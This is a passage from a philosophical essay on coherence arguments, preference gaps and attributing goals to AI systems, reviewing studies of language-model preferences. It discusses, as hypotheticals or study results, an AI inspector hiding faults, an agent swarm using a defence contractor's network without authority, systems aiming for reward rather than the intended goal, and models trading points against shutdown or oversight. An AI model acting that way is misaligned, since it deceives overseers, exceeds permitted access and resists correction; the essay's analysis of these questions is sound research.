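Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot's goal distribution gives 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the building's boiler works, and it has to choose a room. The first room has its own heater and is warm 80% of the time, whether or not the boiler works. The second is warm exactly when the boiler works. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

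| Room | Expected surprise | Information about the boiler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Second | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The robot picks the second room, although that room is less likely to be warm. An expected utility maximiser with utility log g(x) would pick the first, unless it could use the news about the boiler later. The robot gives something up if only warmth counts, but not if learning about the boiler also counts.

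### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turned that sort of question into an objection in 2018, arguing that whatever an agent does, we can find a utility function that it maximises. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent might value that history above every other.

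We can write such a function down. Let h* be the full record of everything the agent does and everything that happens to it. Then let

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The agent's actual behaviour scores 1, the highest score available, even if the agent is a robot that twitches at random. For the diner, h* is the history in which she pays 3p and gets her own slice back, so she scores 1 for doing that. She would have scored 0 if she had kept her slice and her money.

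Neither example contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which leaves us to decide what counts as an outcome. The diner's preferences are circular if the outcomes are slices of pizza, but not if they are whole histories, because then she never faces the same option twice. As Hodgson complained, redescribing the options like this stops the theory from predicting anything, because we can't write down U until we know what the agent did.

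So even if the coherence argument is sound, its conclusion may be empty. People who worry about AI want to know whether a machine will be goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently acting in ways that make certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot fits a utility function but is not goal-directed.

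We can restore the content by limiting what utility may depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, only the state of the world at the final moment has any value. If the diner cares only about what she holds at the end, and likes money, then going round in a circle is worse than doing nothing under every utility function we still allow. (If she values all final states equally, the content disappears again, because everything she could do is equally good.)

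But this restriction needs a defence, because many sensible aims concern how things happen. Someone who goes for a walk returns home with slightly more worn shoes, but nobody would call this a money pump. The brake worker may care about never having lied about a part, and two histories can end with the same parts in the same cars even though she lied in only one. An AI agent that always asked permission before deleting a file would also have an aim of this kind.

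Training might give us reason to expect that AI agents will care only about final states, though no axiom implies it. Developers often score an agent on results, such as whether its code passes a set of tests, and an agent that wastes its time going in circles will score badly. This argument is reasonable, but it depends much more on how people train machines than on the theorem.

Grace replies to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts likewise grants that AI need not be coherent, but thinks the arguments suggest some pressure in that direction. The diner shows how this could work. If she notices her losses and stops preferring mushroom to onion, she will trade until she has an onion slice and then keep it, so she will reliably bring about one outcome. However, she cared about pizza from the start. The twitching robot has no conflicting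 preferences to resolve, so this pressure does not affect it.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley instead argues against the first premise. He examined the theorems cited for it and found that none supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but they do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money, constrain beliefs but not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

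That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that could be false. Thornley focuses on completeness, partly because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

On the revealed preference view, an agent's preferences are automatically complete. A ranking built from choices counts two acceptable options as equally good, even if the agent found them impossible to compare, a point raised in a discussion of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. Thornley distinguishes indifference from incomparability by improving one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, you will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave you as undecided as before. In that case you have a preferential gap, and your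 preferences are incomplete.

A trader could exploit the gap. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. You prefer A to A−, but have no preference between B and either of them. Suppose you hold A, and the trader offers you B for it, then A− for B. You may accept both offers, and if you do, you will have lost a dollar for nothing.

Your preferences did not require you to accept both offers, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. When you swapped A for B, you turned down A. You like A− less than A, so under this policy you refuse A− and keep the album. Refusing does not go against your preferences, because you did not prefer A− to B.

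Thornley argues that the policy could never force you to take an option you like less than another available one, if your strict preferences are transitive, you know what offers are coming, and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose you turn down A and then have to choose between B and C. You would not have turned down A if you liked both B and C less, so at most one of them is worse than A. If that one is B, the policy tells you to take C, which would go against your preferences only if you liked C less than B. But since you like B less than A, you would then also like C less than A, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that at most one of them is worse than A.

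An agent that follows this policy avoids every money pump for completeness, but no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents its preferences. This is a serious problem for the first premise. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that critics need a more compelling case against completeness itself.

A better reply is that training may remove the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent likes apples and oranges but has no rate of exchange between them. Half the time it can choose between three apples and one orange, and half the time between one apple and three oranges. Thornley's policy does not help, because the agent prefers neither option in each choice. If it picks at random, it gets an average of one apple and one orange per choice. An agent that values the fruits equally always takes the three pieces of fruit, and averages one and a half of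 each. Any training process that rewards both fruits will favour the second agent.

An agent with gaps could still do as well if it knew the offers in advance, because it could choose the better plan as a whole. It would behave as if it had a rate of exchange in these situations, while keeping its gaps elsewhere. Designers may also want to keep some gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that have preferences among short runs and among long runs, but none between a short run and a long one. The hope is that such an agent would not resist being switched off.

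### How much it pays to be consistent

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. He points out that nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent may pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be eccentric, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, and a designer might want a machine to treat some disasters this way.

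Bales also notes that successful organisations can have circular preferences. Imagine a company whose three directors rank three plans:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies that vote like this survive in fierce competition, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small or because voting has other advantages. To use the board as a money pump, an outsider would have to know about the cycle, control the right trades and want to exploit it. A swindler could cheat a perfectly consistent board just as easily by giving it false information.

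Consistency also has drawbacks. Making an agent consistent takes effort that developers could spend on teaching it about financial markets, which might protect it better, and exact maximisation over detailed options takes an impractical amount of computation. Bales adds a less obvious drawback for an AI system that designs its own successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of those preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it would pay to replace C with A, which the first system regards as a change for the worse.

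Bales concludes that AI agents will probably face some pressure to approximate expected utility maximisers, particularly in common situations where inconsistency leads to large losses. Similarly, competition disciplined the brake factories only when the price was low.

### The theorem on each reading

Researchers have begun to test whether language models choose consistently between lotteries. Suppose an AI agent's choices across thousands of lotteries satisfied all four axioms. Engineers could then work out its utility function, but on the explanatory reading they would still need to show that something inside the system corresponds to those utilities and produces the choices. A perfect fit would not be enough to show this, because a price per life fitted Robert's decisions perfectly even though he may never have had one in mind.

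The engineers would find it even harder if they didn't know the agent's beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but an agent outside a laboratory acts on its own estimates. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden fact about the patient determines which one works. Suppose the agent switches to the first treatment once the chance that a patient needs it passes 40%. If the agent cares equally about curing every patient, it must think the first treatment is one and a half times as effective as the second, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. But it would switch at the same point if it thought the treatments equally effective and cared one and a half times as much about curing the first kind of patient. Its choices fit both accounts, which give it different goals and different beliefs.

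We can learn more from an agent's choices if we know its goal. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that, under certain conditions, if an agent copes well with enough changes to its environment, we can infer an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. We still would not know whether the system stores such a model.

On the idealising reading, a modeller can assume the axioms without any of this evidence. Tarsney (2025) does so openly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption about what counts as choosing means well, and he is sceptical of coherence arguments for it. A modeller who follows him has to specify the outcomes, since the assumption is empty if outcomes can be whole histories, and has to find out which results depend on which axioms.

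The egg and the album show how she might do that for completeness. An expected utility maximiser that starts with A never ends up with A−, and neither does an agent with preference gaps that follows Thornley's policy, so that result holds without the axiom. But as Tarsney points out, an expected utility maximiser ignores its past choices. If it prefers A− to B, it takes A− whenever it is offered the two. The agent with gaps may take A− on one day and refuse it on another, because by then it has already turned down A. A modeller who predicts its choice from the options alone will sometimes be wrong.

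## Attributing rational agency to artificial systems

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways best explained by attributing them and assuming rationality. On this view, if attributing beliefs and desires to an AI agent explains its behaviour well enough, the agent has them, whatever its internal structure. Engineers who have fitted a utility function to the agent's choices therefore don't also need to find those utilities inside the system.

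### Charity and the intentional stance

Davidson came to a view of this kind by asking how we could understand someone whose language we do not know. An inspector from abroad who joins the brake factory might say "krisk" whenever she picks up a cracked part. The word could mean "cracked", or it could mean "sound" if she wrongly believes that these parts are sound. We can't settle what she means without knowing what she believes, and we learn most of what she believes from what she says. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we assume that her beliefs are mostly true and coherent, and then work out her meaning. On that assumption, "krisk" means "cracked". We may later find that she is wrong about some parts, but Davidson thought that if we could find no interpretation on which she was mostly rational, we would have no reason to attribute beliefs to her at all.

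Dennett's version is about prediction, and it applies more easily to machines. Someone playing against a chess program could try to predict its next move from the physical stance, by calculating what every transistor will do, which is hopeless. She could take the design stance, by reading the code and assuming that the computer runs it properly. Or she could take the intentional stance and assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a good move, so if she leaves her queen undefended, she expects to lose it. This works even if she has never seen the code.

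Dennett also reported a programmer's remark that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark would help anyone playing against the program, but its code contained no such rule. The tendency came from many small procedures working together.

The thermostat is the standard problem case, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20°C and turns the heating on when it believes the room is colder. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) recount in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, accepted attributing beliefs and desires to such machines, though he thought it more useful for machines whose workings we can't see. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett and others set a stricter condition, counting a system as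 a believer only if attributing beliefs explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact.

The thermostat fails this test. The rule "on below 20°C, off above" predicts everything that the attributed belief and desire predict, and is shorter. The attribution can even mislead, because a person who wanted a warm room would also shut the window, which the thermostat does not do. No short rule predicts the chess program's moves as well as "it wants to win" does.

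### Discovery or condition of description?

If we have to assume that a system is rational before we can say what it believes, we can hardly then discover that it is rational. Tiefensee argued on this basis that no experiment could show whether agents are rational. Lee (2010) shows in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* that Davidson himself started from a different position.

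In the 1950s Davidson ran experiments on gambling with Patrick Suppes. They wanted to measure both how likely people thought various events were and how much they valued various prizes, but a choice between gambles depends on both. They used a method of Ramsey's, which works roughly like this (with invented prizes):

1. Find an event E for which the participant is indifferent between "$11 if E happens, otherwise nothing" and "nothing if E happens, otherwise $11". If she maximises expected utility and would rather have $11 than nothing, she must think that E is exactly as likely as not.
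2. Use E to measure utilities. Give nothing a utility of 0 and $11 a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between $4 for certain and $11 if E happens, then $4 has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between $1.50 for certain and $4 if E happens, then $1.50 has a utility of 0.25.
3. Use the utilities to measure other probabilities. If she is indifferent between $1.50 for certain and $11 if it rains tomorrow, she gives rain a 25% chance.

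Every step assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, values the prizes the same way in every gamble, and has transitive preferences. Davidson and Suppes called these assumptions greatly simplified and said that if the predictions failed, they would have to revise the model, its interpretation or both. Lee classes this as a Galilean idealisation, so at this stage Davidson accepted the idealising reading.

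A later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith changed Davidson's mind. Some participants' choices were intransitive at first but became almost perfectly consistent over six sessions, without any reward or correction. If Davidson took a person's real preference to be whichever option she had chosen most often, nearly all the inconsistencies vanished. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology. He eventually concluded that we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes. Similarly, we can't assign weights to objects unless "heavier than" is transitive, and it is hard to describe an experiment that would persuade us it isn't.

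Lee thinks that Davidson drew the wrong lesson. Part of her evidence is that the original method could not detect reversals of preference. If a participant chose one gamble at first and the other when the experimenter reworded the same pair, Davidson and Suppes would have recorded the participant as indifferent. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told their participants the probabilities instead of inferring them from choices. This allowed them to recognise reversals, and they found that rewording a choice regularly produces them.

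We need some assumption of rationality to infer both beliefs and utilities from choices, so to that extent the assumption is a condition of describing an agent. But nothing fixes how much rationality we must assume, and we can relax an assumption once we have another source of evidence, as Kahneman and Tversky did. We still have to find out empirically whether the resulting description predicts choices we have not yet seen.

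Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a test of this kind. In one version, they gave a language model the records of 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each. Some questions asked how likely the patient was to have kidney disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet on it at stated odds. They assumed that a single number, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a patient, and that a higher number always made the model more likely to act as if the patient was ill. They inferred the number from some answers and used it to predict the rest. The test can fail only because of the second assumption, since without it a single number could encode any behaviour. The predictions were much worse for weaker models than for the most capable ones.

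### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a set of characters that researchers created in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character consists of a language model and a plain-English file of its history, goals and observations. Software feeds important entries from the file into the model, which writes a plan for the day, and the plan determines what the character does. One character's file included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. We would struggle to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

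This is enough for an interpretationist, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is also enough for many dispositionalists, who hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Philosophers who think that belief requires conscious experience would also require the system to be conscious.

Representationalism is more demanding in another way. As *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains, it holds that a belief or desire involves an internal state that carries information and can cause behaviour. The Smallville character has an unusually obvious candidate for such a state, a goal written in a file that anyone can open and read. If we deleted that entry and the invitations stopped, we would have the kind of evidence that Davidson's "because" requires. But a sentence about a party has no effect until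 the language model turns it into a plan, so we still have to ask what happens inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take up that question by looking for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

Lederman and Mahowald approach language models through the meaning of the text they produce. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him, even though the copier has no thoughts about him, because we can trace the words back to an author who did. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view for a wide range of text, including sentences that nobody has written before. In a harder case, they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 chose the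 name "Marion Starlight" and said that this person wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction.

The name "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no human author had ever used it for him. It is simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre than to explain the reference by the intention of the person who typed the request or by the reader's interpretation. We can also use the model's intention to predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. If a random text generator had produced the same request, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. A reader's interpretation is not enough either, because a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, even though that sentence means nothing.

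Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that such cases are evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions, and that the strength of the evidence depends on how plausible we find interpretationism. Someone who is 30% confident in interpretationism, and thinks the case would be decisive if interpretationism were true, should be at least 30% confident that the model has these states. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the opposite direction. They also hold that meaning requires intentions, but they find it implausible that language models have the right ones, so they infer that the outputs have no literal meaning. The dispute over whether the name refers to anyone may therefore be a stalemate. The prediction about further questions is better evidence, because we can check it without a theory of meaning.

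List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds a condition about causes. For List, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. A judge uses roughly these conditions to distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. To decide whether they hold, List follows Dennett in asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system this way. But control requires that the system's beliefs and desires be "difference-making causes" of its actions. Suppose an AI that inspects parts rejects one. It would meet this condition if it would have passed the part had it believed the part was sound. List does not claim that any current system has free will.

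### Imitation and inner goals

Language models learn from text in which people often describe what they think and want. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better these systems become at mimicking human language, the more prone we are to see them as human. Berger and Dung (2026) describe an example in *Mask or Mind?* in which researchers asked a GPT model what made it anxious. It replied that the thought of speaking to a large group made its heart race and its palms sweat. The model has no heart or palms, and its reply matches what people say about stage fright, so the reply is poor evidence that the model fears anything.

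This objection has stronger and weaker versions. On the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", their text continues patterns without meaning anything, and attributing beliefs to them only misleads us. Shanahan and his colleagues later proposed that the model plays characters. We can say that Hamlet kills Polonius because he takes him for Claudius, without attributing that belief to the actor. A more recent version, which Berger and Dung call the persona selection view, adds a mechanism by which the network learns to represent the beliefs and desires of many characters, and later training favours one of them, the helpful assistant.

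If the parrot view were right, attributing beliefs to a model would not help us predict its behaviour, but Smolin and Wilder found that it helps a good deal with the best models. The role-play views are harder to test because a model playing a role would behave much as it would if it had real beliefs. These views may even turn out to be no different from the view they oppose. According to Berger and Dung, David Chalmers holds that a model that never drops a character thereby realises the character and has its mental states, at least in an interpretationist sense.

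Role-play makes a difference when the model can switch characters, or when the character is not very single-minded. Suppose an AI inspector plays a slightly dishonest employee. It might hide a fault to avoid trouble but not disable the cameras, even if disabling them would serve its supposed goal, because few such employees in its training text go that far. To predict its behaviour, we would need to know about the character as well as the incentives.

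Another objection is that the usefulness of these attributions shows nothing about inner goals. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

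Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism against this charge. In an exchange on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. We accept that there are plates because our best geology needs them to explain what we observe, and nobody calls them "as-if" objects. He thinks a system likewise has beliefs if our best account of its behaviour needs them, whether or not it contains structured representations. The blogger replies that geologists infer the plates as causes of what they observe, which seems to be more than an "as-if" claim.

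Goldstein's comparison is a good answer to the suspicion that beliefs exist only in the observer's mind, but it does not justify quick attributions. Profit maximisation fitted all three brake factory managers until the price rose, but an interpretationist should not have concluded that all three wanted profit, because an attribution must also fit what the agent would do in a wide range of situations that have not arisen. Similarly, if a firm's AI inspector has reported every fault for a year, but always under supervision, the firm cannot yet say, by the interpretationist's own standard, that the inspector wants faults to come to light.

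### Which thing is the agent?

Suppose a factory runs two copies of the same language model, instructing one to keep recalls to a minimum and the other to catch every possible fault. When both are shown the same hairline crack, the first passes the part and the second rejects it. If we treat the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which both copies share) as the agent, its preferences look inconsistent, but if we treat each copy with its instructions as a separate agent, both may be perfectly consistent. We therefore need to specify what counts as the system before we can judge whether it is rational.

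Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates for the LLM interlocutor: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" that may be spread over several machines, and a thread (the sequence of processing that makes up one conversation). Chalmers prefers virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Goldstein also treats each conversation as a separate agent, and he suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. Smolin and Wilder offer some support. They let a model reason about a case, then split the conversation into branches and questioned each one. The model's beliefs had shifted during the reasoning, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running copy from those of the underlying model.

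The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that a conversation lacks the continuity of a mind. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia or Texas, connected only by the text so far. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer that Birch should look for continuity in the conversation, because the character belongs to it and not to any machine.

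Keeling and Street compare a conversation with a language model to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. We could predict much of the game by attributing minds to the Queen and the Bard, but attributing minds to the players explains it more simply and more robustly. For example, it can explain why the Bard falls silent when Callum's phone rings. Keeling and Street think that a conversation with a language model has no such simpler explanation, and that the character is therefore a "real pattern" in Dennett's sense and has a mind if interpretationism is true. This depends on how stable the character is. If a user can end it by asking the model to stop pretending, an explanation that mentions only the character is incomplete, just as an explanation that mentions only the Bard would leave out Callum's phone.

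An AI agent with tools and memory is harder still to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks Claude to speed up its internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults GPT-7 and works with a cluster of small Qwen agents and the family's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some part of this swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. The swarm could contain eighteen Claudes or only one, and the Qwen agents might be separate agents or mere appendages.

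Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals. (These terms are unrelated to thin and thick rationality.) They think the law will need thick identity, since a penalty deters only if it falls on the AI whose goals led to the harm. They propose companies that humans own and AIs run. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly organised companies would run out of money and computing power.

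This repeats Alchian's argument about selection and has the same limits. Bales pointed out that companies can survive with circular preferences. Even if selection did produce coherent companies, the models inside them might still disagree. Also, not every product with several "agents" contains several things with goals. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, point out that developers often split a job between agents much as a programmer splits a program into subroutines, which doesn't imply that the agents have different motivations.

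### Formal definitions of an agent

Laurent Orseau and two colleagues turned Dennett's stances into rival hypotheses in *Agents and Devices* (2018). A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent hypothesis describes it by a goal that we assume it acts to achieve. We then use Bayes' rule to infer which kind of hypothesis the system's behaviour supports.

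Here is a crude version with invented figures. A robot on a floor of 100 squares can move in four directions. It makes ten moves, each bringing it closer to a charging point, and stops there. A device that moved at random would make exactly those moves with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. An agent whose goal is equally likely to be any of the 100 squares, and which makes the best move 90% of the time, would have the charging point as its goal and make those moves with a probability of 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035. If we started out thinking the two equally likely, we should now think the robot is over 3,600 times more likely to be such an agent than a random device.

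But suppose all ten moves were to the north. A device that picks a direction and keeps to it 90% of the time would do this with probability 0.25 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.087, so the moves favour this device over the agent by 25 to 1. To tell the two apart, we could put a wall in the robot's way or start it on the other side of the charging point.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal test of agency, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat fails this test because, if we replaced its heater with a cooling unit, it would still switch the unit on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat together with its engineer passes, because the engineer would notice the change and rewire it. A language model with fixed weights will adapt only if its input reveals that its actions now have different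 effects. If developers retrained it in the changed world, it would probably adapt even without such input. Whether a language model counts as an agent may therefore depend on whether we test the model alone or together with its training.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues made agency a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, with some allowance for error, than by supposing that it chooses at random. Take an AI inspector that must pass or reject each part, and say that the goal of rejecting cracked parts picks out its actual choice 90% of the time. In the simplest case, its score is

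0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per part.

An inspector would score 1 if it always acted on the goal and 0 if it chose by tossing a coin. If we don't know the goal, we can look for the one that gives the highest score. But, as with utility functions, we first have to decide what the goal may be about. Otherwise the twitching robot would score highly for the goal of twitching.

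| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Device, because a short rule predicts it | Not an agent, unless we include its engineer | Up to 1 bit per decision |
| Robot that repeats its twitches | Device | Not an agent | 0 for any goal that the twitches do not affect |
| Chess program | Agent, because no short rule predicts its moves | Agent, if its search takes in changes to the rules | Up to 5 bits per move with 32 legal moves |

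None of these definitions requires the system to have a particular internal structure. They make interpretationism more precise, and they suit the idealising reading because a modeller can use them to decide when it is worth assuming that a system has a goal. On the explanatory reading, a high score is only a reason to start looking for the cause of the behaviour.

### Reward and goal

Since developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, it is tempting to think that we already know what these systems want, namely reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple method, the software changes the network's weights θ after each attempt as follows:

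new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The reward determines only how far the weights move in that direction. The network need not receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it.

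Suppose an AI inspector is equally likely to pass or reject a part. If it rejects one and earns a reward of 1, training strengthens whatever led to the rejection. In the simplest set-up, with a learning rate of α = 1, the chance that it will reject a similar part rises from 50% to 73%. A reward of 0 would have left that chance unchanged.

We can't tell from the rewards which goal the system learned. Suppose every cracked part in the training set came from one supplier and carried a blue stamp. A system that rejects cracked parts, one that rejects stamped parts and one that does whatever it expects to earn reward would all act the same way and earn the same reward. They would behave differently only when the factory changed its supplier.

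Turner's argument leaves open the possibility that a system could come to pursue reward. Developers can break the link between stamps and cracks by adding cracked parts without stamps and stamped parts without cracks. But if the people scoring the attempts sometimes make predictable mistakes, a system that aims for a high score will score better than one that aims to find cracks, so training will favour it. What the system ends up pursuing depends on how varied the training was and how accurate the scoring was. On the persona selection view that Berger and Dung describe, training instead strengthens whichever picture of the assistant's character best predicts the replies that earn reward, and that character need not care about reward.

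Training, like the market that selected among brake factories, can favour only what is tried, so it never strengthens an action that the model does not take. But the market eliminates whole firms and leaves the survivors unchanged, whereas training changes a single network in small steps. Training can also be more exacting, because it keeps favouring the better of two good attempts, while a factory survives if it makes any profit.

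The pressure from training can still stop. Many methods compare the reward for each attempt with the average for a batch, so once every attempt earns the maximum, the difference is zero and reward no longer changes the weights, whatever aim lies behind the attempts. A firm also stays under pressure because it has to cover its costs every year, whereas developers usually fix a model's weights at release. An inspection model that had learned to look for blue stamps would keep doing so until someone noticed that it was passing cracked brakes and retrained it.

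## How consistently AI systems choose and pursue goals

Developers cannot tell what goal a system has from the rewards used to train it, so researchers have to study its behaviour. Some ask language models which of two outcomes they prefer and check whether the answers fit a utility function. Others give a model a task and measure how consistently it works to complete it. Most of this research bears on the view of rational agency as a modelling idealisation, because it measures how well a simple description of a goal predicts behaviour. Researchers have much less evidence about what produces the behaviour, which they would need to test whether rational agency explains it.

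### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how likely each model was to choose one over the other.

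They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Because the models did not always repeat their answers, each utility was a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time.

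Larger models chose more consistently. One test looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, and the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Under the expected utility rule, the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, equals the average utility of its prizes. Larger models also came closer to this rule.

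Mazeika and colleagues' results are good evidence of thin rationality, because they fixed the outcomes in advance and so could not have rescued a failed prediction by redescribing the options. But their method hides some kinds of inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", whichever outcome is labelled A, swapping the order gives each outcome half the votes, and the analysis treats the model as indifferent. Davidson and Suppes would have made the same mistake about people who reversed their choices when the wording changed. A forced choice also can't reveal a preferential gap. A model with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album must still name one, and Mazeika and colleagues took models' growing decisiveness as a sign that their preferences were complete. To tell a gap from indifference, they would have had to improve one of the options slightly and ask again.

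They also checked whether the fitted utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, far more often than chance, but they named something else in a large minority of cases.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probe did almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices. This bears on the explanatory reading because it shows that the activity contains information about the ranking, but the model may not use that information when it chooses. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the activity and checking whether the choices change as the utilities predict.

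The study's most widely quoted figure, that GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, needs the same care. Mazeika and colleagues derived this rate from curves they fitted to the model's choices, much as we derived a price per life from the decisions of Robert, the hospital manager. Nobody asked GPT-4o for the rate, and it might have denied having one. The study covered models available by early 2025, so the trend with model size is more informative than any one model's values.

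### Points against penalties

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points and has the goal of maximising them. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The prompt rates the penalty from 0 (none) to 10. In a sixth version there is no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time. Each model played each version 50 times at each of the 11 ratings.

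A model that seeks points but also tries to avoid deletion should pick 3 when the deletion rating is low and stop picking it at some higher rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, switching at a rating of about 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as the deletion rating rose above zero, but most other penalties did not change its choice. Of 48 combinations of model and version, 5 showed a clear trade-off, 17 a weak one and 26 none.

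Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences, but their figures support a weaker claim. A model that picks 3 every time, however much hardware it stands to lose, is perfectly consistent if it cares only about points, and it was prompted to care about points. A missing trade-off is therefore evidence against the thick assumption that models value their hardware or their survival, but not against thin rationality.

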